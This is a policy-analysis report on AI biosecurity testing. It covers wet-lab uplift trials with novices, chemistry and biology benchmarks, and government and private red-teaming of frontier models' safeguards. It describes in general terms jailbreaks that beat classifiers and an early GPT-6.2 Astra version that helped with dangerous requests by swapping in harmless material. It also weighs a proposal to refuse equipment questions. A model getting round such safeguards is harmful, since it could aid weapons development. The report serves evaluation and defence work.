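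Developers' own tests have changed in the same direction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that appeared with OpenAI's November release. In the first, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so it cannot have seen the answers in training. In the second, the model must invent new methods for prediction problems in biology and is marked separately for accuracy and novelty. In the third, an outside company, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model could carry out alone.

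All of these tests are more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but apart from SecureBio's robot runs they take place entirely on a computer. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, who worked for many years in and around biodefence, introduces a review that focuses mainly on the gap between such tests and real-world risk. Better computer-based tests can show that a model is no longer limited by its knowledge or planning, but not that a person using it would succeed in the laboratory.

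### How little there is on chemistry

Almost everything above concerns biology. Neither joint report includes a chemistry test. In May 2024 UK AISI published one group of advanced chemistry questions, with its three experts. The trends report adds expert scores for the chemistry set (48%) and troubleshooting (38%), and two lines on a chart comparing models with the experts.

Even the main result, how models compare with expert chemists, is unclear. UK AISI wrote that models had far surpassed experts in biology, with chemistry "quickly catching up", which could mean that models were approaching the chemists or that they had passed them by a smaller margin. Elsewhere in the same report, it says that models now outperform people with doctorates on open questions in both subjects. The plasmid test has no published counterpart in chemistry, such as a task in which a model plans how to make a harmless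 compound and a program checks the route.

The American centre contributed to Scale AI's DualChem benchmark. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) dates the underlying research agreement to February 2025, 20 months before the benchmark appeared. Government experts advised on the benchmark's scope and on how to sort its questions. DualChem tests whether a model helps when the same chemistry could serve research or harm, and where the model's protections fall short. This is more useful to safeguard designers than a comparison with experts, because it can show them which kinds of request get through.

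But this is one benchmark, and a company published it. Governments have published almost nothing from their own tests on whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

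## What laboratory experiments showed, at Los Alamos and elsewhere

A model that outscores biologists on written questions adds to the danger only if someone can turn its answers into working experiments. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned by practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Test scores overstate the risk if the model can't teach a beginner these skills.

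Experts disagree about how high a barrier tacit knowledge is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that security professionals rely on it too heavily, because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. They have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but finding out how much a model helps a beginner takes an uplift study in a real laboratory. Researchers have published very few of these studies, and a US national laboratory ran one of the first.

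### What Los Alamos and OpenAI set out to study

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would study how GPT-4o, then the latest model behind ChatGPT, could help people in a working laboratory. They were most interested in its voice and vision, which would let a beginner show the model a bench through a camera and ask what had gone wrong instead of describing the problem in writing. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that previous tests had found a "mild uplift" from GPT-4 in information about biological threats, but only on written tasks.

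OpenAI said the study's participants would include both experts and novices, while Los Alamos mentioned only experts. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), the first experiment would help someone without training in molecular biology do basic tasks.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported the results 17 months later. The pilot study included only novices and didn't test voice or vision. In early trials, volunteers found the voice and video distracting and mostly ended up reading the text. Some disliked the voice or its frequent questions, and others struggled to point the camera at their work. The team therefore switched to o1, which the volunteers used by typing. The researchers still expect voice and vision to matter for unskilled users once the interfaces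 improve, so the question the partners announced in 2024 remains open.

### Ten beginners and a harmless protein

The researchers randomly split ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use o1.

The task was to make *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The task is harmless, but it requires putting new DNA into bacteria, a basic skill of genetic engineering. It took about three days, and each day's work depended on the day before. Staff then checked the samples for proinsulin by mass spectrometry. Participants who failed could try a second time.

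| Outcome | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and o1 (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Finished, and staff detected proinsulin | 2 | 3 |

These numbers come from the researchers' table of results for each participant. Their text says that one more person in the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, but the table shows two. "One" is probably a slip, because the text also gives the group's final total as three, which is right only if two more people succeeded on that attempt.

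Most people who failed did so on the second day, when they had to grow the bacteria to the right density and switch on production. On the first attempt, one of four internet users and three of five model users got through that day. Everyone who reached the third day completed it.

The model group did better on every measure, but the lead is two people at most. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, shows how little that proves. Suppose that o1 made no difference, and that the same four people would have finished on the first attempt whichever group they were in. Then chance alone decided how many of the four landed in the model group. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, and they divide up like this:

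| Successful people who land in the model group | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 (the actual result) | 50 |
| 4 | 5 |

The two-sided *p*-value includes every split, in either direction, that is no more likely than the actual one. These splits account for 5 + 50 + 50 + 5 = 110 of the 210 possible ways, so the *p*-value is about 0.52. If o1 were useless, a split at least this uneven would turn up in about half of all such experiments. This does not mean that there is a 52% chance that o1 was useless. For the other two rows, the *p*-value is 1, because the number of successes is odd and they are split as evenly as possible.

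With five people in each group, only a split of four to none, five to one or five to none would have met the usual 5% significance threshold, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their results are "consistent with" uplift, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

### Expert help and the red button

Biologists at Los Alamos also helped the participants. When someone was stuck, an expert might help them write another prompt without telling them the next step. People who could go no further received brief guidance before their second attempt. The help let the researchers see more of the procedure, but it makes the success rates harder to interpret, especially on the second attempt, because a lone attacker would not have a biologist to help.

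In early trials, the version of ChatGPT with voice and vision frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem. It seemed to go away with o1, though people complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

The researchers got an idea for a safeguard from these mistakes, which was the closest the study came to helping with one. If beginners often get stuck at the equipment, a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines. The researchers probably would not have got this idea from a written test, because it doesn't involve operating equipment.

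The idea that models should refuse questions about equipment needs much more evidence. The existing evidence comes largely from a version of ChatGPT that the researchers dropped from the final experiment. Refusing to give wrong instructions protects nobody. The case for refusing would be stronger with a newer model that gives correct instructions, but refusals would also frustrate students and technicians using unfamiliar machines, and an attacker could look for the manual or a video instead. Adding a third group, whose model refuses questions about equipment, would show whether the idea works.

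### The argument against significance tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should record each mistake and how the model changed the way people worked, rather than aim for statistical significance. They write that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. In their view, nobody currently uses these studies to make a single go or no-go decision.

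They are right that watching people closely is valuable, as the red button shows. But the differences between people are a reason to test for significance. Without a test, nobody can tell whether three successes against one came from the model or from who happened to be in each group.

Developers also decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company won't release a model it rates "High" in biology, its label for models that can meaningfully help novices, until it is confident it has reduced the risk enough. A detailed description of ten people would help with that decision, but a reliable estimate of the model's effect would help more.

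The researchers suggest setting the size of the model group to at least one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the group would need at least 100 people. A group of five suits an attacker who gives up after one failure in five. Even 100 people might be too few to find rare successes. If the model enabled one user in 100 to succeed, about 37% of groups of that size would contain no such user.

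The researchers also say that a good task should be, in order of importance, safe, too hard for most people without a model, realistic for the attacker in question, divided into stages that people can attempt separately, and objectively scored. They say the proinsulin task was not hard enough, since three of the five internet users finished it, although with expert help. They suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

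### What OpenAI did with the study

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said it was developing wet-lab tests with Los Alamos and using other tests as an early indicator, according to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help a novice make a weapon, because doing so takes hands-on skills that a model can't replace.

The Los Alamos study might have tested that claim, but OpenAI released the model before the study ended and relied instead on three multiple-choice tests. On one of them, the final model scored 81%, while experts with access to Google had scored about 79%. A model that matches experts on a written test may still be useless to a beginner in the laboratory, but the test score is not evidence that the model is useless.

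In June 2025, OpenAI mentioned the partnership in one sentence of a long post on its biological safeguards and reported no results from it. OpenAI also wrote that it trains its models to withhold detailed steps and laboratory troubleshooting when a request could serve either research or harm. This training covers more than refusing to explain equipment, and OpenAI did not credit Los Alamos with it.

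Two weeks later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said that the partners were laying "the groundwork for safeguards" and that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills. It did not mention that there were only ten participants.

In December 2025, the month of the pilot paper, OpenAI published its own wet-lab evaluation with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 improved a laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, but the study did not test whether it could help a beginner. OpenAI does not appear to have cited the Los Alamos results or changed a safeguard because of them. It may have learned something informally, since the Los Alamos researchers thank two OpenAI staff members for technical help and discussions.

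Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research fund, and OpenAI supplied the models. This was good for the study's independence because OpenAI did not pay the people judging its models. It also put OpenAI under no obligation to use their findings.

### UK AISI's study of written protocols

For its best-known result on novices, UK AISI asked people without expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus, which means producing live virus from genetic material. It reports that people with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

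Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely". But odds and likelihood are nearly the same only when success is rare:

| Success with the internet alone | Success at 4.7 times the odds | How many times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

UK AISI has not published the two success rates, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest. It did not give the number of participants either. If the confidence interval is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two groups, one this narrow would require at least about 260 protocols. One person may have written several of them. Even so, the effect on writing is much less likely to be due to chance than the difference at Los Alamos.

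Transformer also wrote that UK AISI had tested this ability in a wet lab. However, UK AISI itself described carrying out only a selection of AI-written protocols there, and it did not say that its novices had carried out the protocols they wrote.

UK AISI mentions separate internal studies in which novices worked in a laboratory. It says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, but gives no success rates, number of participants or comparison with people who had only the internet. Participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or more determined participants may have both asked more questions and practised more.

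The institute said in December 2025 that it hoped to publish more of this work, but it does not appear to have done so. These unpublished studies may be the best evidence any government has on the question.

### Active Site's trial of 153 novices

The largest public trial came from Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, through eight weeks of work in summer 2025. Active Site randomly chose 77 of them to use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

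Conditions were much harder than at Los Alamos. Participants received a goal but no instructions, had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones, and had no expert to ask. Three core tasks together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

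| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the model group. A one-sided test of whether models helped gave a *P* value of 0.759. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the model group about three-quarters of the time.

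One of the models was OpenAI's o3. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, drew its account from one of the people who ran the trial. It reports that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet people who could use it were no better at completing the whole sequence than people with Google and YouTube.

However, the trial doesn't show that models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

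The individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of model users succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of internet users. The model group was ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues later combined evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they chose the analysis after seeing the results. It is still a better guide than the headline figures because it uses information from people who finished only some of the tasks.

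The trial also shows that a task can be too hard. Los Alamos recommended using a task that hardly anyone could finish without a model. Active Site used one, but hardly anyone could finish it with a model either. Scoring each stage separately, which Los Alamos also recommended, partly solves this problem.

### Why the results differ

The British and American results measure different things, so they are less contradictory than they look. A model can write a protocol almost entirely by itself, and the novice only has to ask for it and copy it out. At the bench, the novice has to notice when something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer.

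Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to do things that are hard to put into words. Two in five model users never uploaded a photograph, so they did not use the models' ability to interpret images. People who used the models more were not clearly better at keeping cells alive, which is a reason to be cautious about UK AISI's finding that more active users did better.

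The models' own mistakes explain another part of the gap. For the SecureBio and RAND study *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a step in the DNA task, choosing the right pieces from a list, that needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

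By the new count, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the physical part of the task was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% assuming all 56 had chosen correctly. Some failures that seemed to come from poor manual skill were planning errors, so beginners could improve a lot even with the same manual skill. This doesn't show that models gave worse advice than the internet, because the internet group also had to choose the pieces.

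Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Newer models are still unreliable planners, though. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a computer-based test of similar work, GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of the protocol-development tasks. Given ten tries, it solved 36 of the 50 at least once. An expert could often pick out the good attempt, but a beginner might not, and most of the remaining errors are ones an experienced biologist would check for.

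Computer tests can also underestimate a model. The robot programs in *ABC-Bench* (2026) worked better in the real laboratory than in simulation. The researchers think this is because they showed the model its error messages in the laboratory until the program ran, whereas in simulation it did not always check its own work. A robot also removes some of the manual work that gives beginners trouble.

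### How well harmless tasks stand in for dangerous ones

The trial was easier in some ways than what an attacker would face. Active Site says the virus it used is generally considered easier to make than influenza, and it gave participants an equipped laboratory and every material they needed, which an attacker would have to find. The trial was also harder in some ways, because an attacker could work for more than eight weeks, study at home, ask other people for help and use better tools.

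The best available check on how experts read these proxies is a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 people. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict Active Site's results, and reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

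Most of the forecasters thought success at these tasks would be strongly associated with the ability to make an influenza virus. This was an opinion, not a measurement, but it affected how they used the evidence. After they learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of model users succeeded, compared with 5% of internet users, it rose to 0.7%. A laboratory trial can therefore inform a government's view of the risk even when it finds no significant effect.

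Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. No public laboratory trial appears to have measured how much models help trained biologists. OpenAI planned to include them in 2024, but the published pilot left them out. METR expects such trials to be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

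### Slow trials and fast releases

Los Alamos took 17 months from announcement to results, and by then o1 was a year old. Active Site's trial occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR, so they can't use a trial of this kind to decide whether to release a particular model.

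Both teams therefore want to combine slow trials with quick tests. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a large study to find out exactly where a model helps, followed by computer tests that recreate those moments for each new model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a similar test, with 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw laboratory data, but it measures agents alone and not the people using them. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict anything. These checks are needed more now because Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many existing biology questions are no longer very informative about new models.

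Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost about $3.8 million, nearly 40% of the American centre's annual budget but about 5% of UK AISI's. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and says adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place.

METR accepts that a trial completed after a model's release comes too late if the developer can no longer change the model, as with open-weight models. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because a good classifier can take months to develop. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025, when it began adding protections while its laboratory studies were still under way.

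So far, developers have paid for some of the best public evidence. *Latest from the FMF* describes a large wet-lab study that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. This appears to be the Active Site trial, since Active Site thanks both organisations and the design is the same. Each funder had one seat on the advisory board that approved publication, but neither had authority over the design. The published result, that models helped less than expected, suited the industry. A government could fund the next trial and commit to publishing the main figures whatever the result.

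Active Site plans to repeat its work. The forecasters expected about 7% of model users to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, but nobody appears to have published results from one. The newest public evidence on what beginners can do in a laboratory with a model's help therefore dates from the summer of 2025, before any of today's leading models existed.

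## Whether government findings changed what developers released

Nobody can see what a developer would have released without government testers, so outsiders have to infer the testers' influence from developers' system cards, government reports and the dates of both. A government finding is more likely to have changed a release if other testers had looked for the same flaw and missed it.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

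OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the US government since August 2024, longer than any other developer, so their releases give the longest record. The main sources on the newest releases are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio is a nonprofit, so its work gives some idea of what developers can learn without a government.

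| Release | Who tested chemistry or biology, and for how long | What they found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI, for a limited period before release | US AISI: weaker than experts on most laboratory questions. UK AISI: not disclosed | The published biology results gave little reason for a change |
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI, for a limited period before release | US AISI: weaker than experts on most laboratory questions. UK AISI: not disclosed | The published biology results gave little reason for a change |
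| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | US AISI (later CAISI) and UK AISI attacked the classifiers, as part of about a year's work with Anthropic | Ways past the classifiers, number not disclosed | Patches, better filtering and one redesign, some perhaps after release |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July and August 2025 | UK AISI, from May to August; CAISI also had access to safeguard prototypes | Seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and one that beat every layer of GPT-5 | Patched the seven before release, and was apparently still patching the last when GPT-5 came out |
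| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio, plus four private organisations that looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI names no government body in its account of the biological safeguards | Higher refusal of dangerous requests than the previous model, and no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | Credits its own robustness training for the improvement |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio, from 26 October to 13 November | An early version rarely refused one class of request once its outer protections were off | Supplied a version that refused every such request |

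The 2025 releases are the only ones in the table for which a developer credits government testers with finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards. A year later, OpenAI publicly credited private testers instead. The GPT-6 Astra card still lists work by UK AISI, but under alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and monitorability (how well people can follow what it is doing from its written reasoning). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) again lists UK AISI under misalignment. The institute's own publication on GPT-6.2, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), is about hacking.

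UK AISI may have done unpublished biological work on these models. OpenAI describes its safeguards section as a public summary of a longer internal report. It says the internal report informed the decision to launch and includes details that could help attackers. A jailbreak found by a government would be an obvious detail to keep in the internal report. However, OpenAI publicly credited UK AISI for biology work in 2025 and named SecureBio for biology work in 2026.

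### Why Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. For biology, the main addition was classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful information. Four months later, the Opus 4 models were still the only ones that had them.

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) calls this decision precautionary. Claude's results on Anthropic's evaluations had improved until the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

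Under this standard, Anthropic could act once it lost confidence that Opus 4 was safe, without anyone having to show that the model was dangerous. Anthropic says its own evaluations were enough to remove that confidence. A government test that also found the model very capable would have supported a decision Anthropic already had reason to make. To change the decision, a government would have needed strong evidence that the model was harmless.

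Anthropic's evidence includes a virology test designed by SecureBio, with questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading experts answering questions in their own specialities to scoring comfortably above them.

The second is a set of trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts then marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. People using Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would have made the plan fail.

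The third was a small laboratory trial from 2024 with an earlier Claude model. Eight people carried out basic procedures, and those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for a model to help. Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive but took it as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people suppose.

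Anthropic based its decision to add protections on written tests, while its only laboratory result showed no benefit from the model. Government laboratory results could have helped, but Los Alamos did not publish its own small trial until seven months after the release of Opus 4, and UK AISI has never published success rates from its laboratory studies of novices.

The public evidence shows the two governments testing how well the protections resisted attack. Anthropic's account of the governments' attacks on its classifiers covers about a year, so some of the repairs it describes may have been made after Opus 4 was released.

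Government capability tests may also have influenced the ASL-3 decision itself. Anthropic says it "benefited immensely" from testing by CAISI and UK AISI before release, but it does not say what they found or connect their findings with that decision. The omission is frustrating because Anthropic is usually open about its tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts its Claude 4 report among the most detailed of that spring.

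Anthropic would probably have turned on its ASL-3 protections without any government tests, because its own policy and results both supported doing so. Without those tests, the classifiers might have been easier to beat on the day of release, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. Governments may also have encouraged companies to take biological weapons seriously in the first place, but through political attention rather than test findings.

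### A closer judgement on Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at "CB-1", which covers help with making known chemical and biological weapons, rather than "CB-2", which covers help with new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That judgement carried over to later models. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, so it gave the model the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. If the company had rated the risk from Mythos 5 too low, it could have repeated the mistake with each model it compared with Mythos 5.

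Government knowledge should matter more in a close case like this one. A company can estimate what a beginner lacks by recruiting beginners, but it will find it much harder to learn what an organised group or a state weapons programme lacks. Anthropic has written that governments know more about what such people plan and intend. If intelligence officers knew that a group had materials and staff but was stuck on one problem, cleared testers could check whether the model solves that problem. Anthropic presents the CB-1 judgement as its own, so there is no public sign of whether a government helped.

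### How OpenAI set its warning levels

OpenAI similarly had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level, meaning the model could help an expert pursue a new pathogen. OpenAI already had protections for the "High" level, where a model could help a novice with a known pathogen.

OpenAI used four prediction tasks, each with its own warning level. Most relied on unpublished laboratory results from companies and academics, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. In one task, the model predicted how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, below the warning level of 0.600. Its scores on the other three tasks were further below their warning levels.

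OpenAI calls these levels preliminary and says they are difficult to set. For three of the tasks, it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, without saying whether any of them worked for a government. If the experts had persuaded OpenAI to set the level for the gene therapy task at 0.500, the same model would have crossed it. That would not have been conclusive, since the levels are only indicative, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate further.

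Government testers might have more effect by helping developers choose a warning threshold than by reporting another score. The British government says its testers helped companies develop such thresholds. If a developer said which threshold it had changed and why, that would be good evidence of influence without requiring anyone to publish dangerous details.

### How much of the attacking OpenAI can now do itself

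The GPT-6 Astra card also gives some idea of what OpenAI can do without UK AISI's attackers. OpenAI tried a fixed set of hostile prompts on the model without the classifiers that protect it in use. GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in the summer, refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison favours the newer model because OpenAI had designed the prompts to beat the older ones. But half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of the training, so the improvement was not simply the result of training against the same attacker.

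OpenAI attributes the gain to new training against attacks. Much of its internal testing uses automated programs that search for jailbreaks and can read the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies. UK AISI's testers had similar advantages in 2025. One part of the automated work on GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip.

The four private organisations also had more information than a customer would. OpenAI told them which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt, and they already knew its systems from earlier launches. Their access was closer to what UK AISI had in 2025, although they apparently did not see everything UK AISI had seen.

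None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for breadth and for keeping the model useful. Either the safeguards had become very hard to beat, or the four were not skilled enough to beat them. UK AISI could help settle this by attacking GPT-6 Astra's biological safeguards itself. It had broken every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so if it failed too, that would be much stronger evidence that the safeguards work. If it succeeded, OpenAI would know that private testing could not yet fully replace government testing.

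### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

The clearest recent case of an outside finding followed by a change in a biological safeguard involves no government tester. SecureBio gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 October | It gives OpenAI its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated candidates for release |
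| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

SecureBio received three versions of the same underlying model. One had all the protections that customers would get, another lacked the biological classifiers but kept the model's trained refusals, and a third had neither. SecureBio could compare them to see what each layer of protection did.

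One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help with a particular class of dangerous biological request. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models refused all of these requests, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio gave it only partial credit for this, because someone could apply the same advice to the original material.

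After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI sent an updated version, and SecureBio found that it refused every request in the test with the classifiers off. The process, from finding the weakness to checking the fix, took less than three weeks and ended before the release.

The repair was to the model's own refusals, a second line of defence behind the classifiers. In versions with the full protections, the classifiers had blocked all of these requests throughout. The model's refusals matter when someone gets past the classifiers, or when OpenAI switches them off for a trusted user. If people made 10,000 such requests and the classifiers missed 1%, 100 would reach the model. Refusing all of those instead of 2.1% would reduce the number answered from about 98 to zero.

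That calculation assumes that a request that gets past the classifiers is no more likely than any other to get past the model's refusals. A jailbreak might get past both. OpenAI says it trains the two layers separately to make this less likely, but the refusals would still add less protection than the example suggests.

It is also unclear who found the problem first. In the passage of the GPT-6.2 card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests after it saw that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. The passage does not mention SecureBio. OpenAI might have been describing the same problem, or a related one that its own staff had already noticed. The new version came after SecureBio's report, which supports SecureBio's account, but OpenAI may already have been working on a fix.

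The test of the fix was also fairly easy to pass. SecureBio reports the 100% figure for the same test that the first version failed, so it shows that OpenAI fixed the known problem. New questions of the same kind would have better tested whether the model had learned the general rule.

An earlier case is even weaker evidence of influence. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% on the same benchmark. OpenAI reports the improvement but does not say that SecureBio's result prompted it, and OpenAI's new training could explain it just as well.

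### Whether the state was needed

If a nonprofit can find a weakness in four days and get it fixed before release, a developer may not need a government tester for this kind of work. SecureBio was also more open about its findings than the British government usually is. Two weeks after release, it named the model, which UK AISI seldom does in biology, and gave refusal rates before and after the change.

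The UK government had a small part in SecureBio's work, which complicates the comparison. SecureBio and UK AISI together built ReproBAIT, one of the tests SecureBio ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. That test did not reveal the problem with refusals, but some of what a private tester knows may come from working with a government one.

The other complication is that UK AISI, which had better access, found an attack on GPT-5 that private testers had missed. The GPT-6.2 finding took less ingenuity, since it came from running a standard set of requests on a version with one layer switched off. SecureBio's success shows that private testers can catch a clear step backwards, but not that they would have found the GPT-5 attack.

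Judging by these releases, government testers made the biggest difference in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were building new safeguards and few outsiders had deep access. Their contribution in biology is much harder to see in 2026. They may now be contributing less, or their work may not be publicly reported.

### Classified knowledge

In principle, governments can offer knowledge that private testers would lack however much access they had. Government scientists may know which technical problems stopped past weapons programmes, and intelligence services may know what particular groups are trying to do now. The National Nuclear Security Administration drew on this kind of knowledge for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

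No developer appears to have described a similar case in chemistry or biology. Anthropic argues in general terms that government knowledge of attackers complements a company's knowledge of AI, but gives no example of a safeguard that resulted.

OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question an unprotected version of GPT-6.2 Astra in a secure setting, according to Turner, who quotes the system card. The experts gave it short, open-ended prompts, as someone with little knowledge might when looking for dangerous ideas, and tried to draw out sensitive information that was not public. They kept the details within the testing group and reported only their overall verdict that the model was weak at inventing new biological threats.

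Experts like these can recognise a dangerous idea, but they probably cannot tell whether it matches a classified one or whether a real group is close to being able to use it. Scientists with security clearances could answer those questions through their own tests, but the results would be harder to publish. Even confirming that a model had reproduced a classified fact could give the fact away.

So the lack of a public case is weak evidence that classified knowledge has made no difference. A developer could still report, without giving the reason, that it had tightened a biological safeguard after a classified test. Anthropic and the nuclear agency published much more than that.

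### A view across rival companies

A government can also test models from companies that would not show their unfinished work to each other. If their agreements allowed it, testers who found an attack on one company's classifier could try it on the others and warn every vulnerable company. In 2025, seven universal attacks carried over from one OpenAI model to another. A published case of testers warning one company about an attack they found on a rival's classifier would be much better evidence for this advantage.

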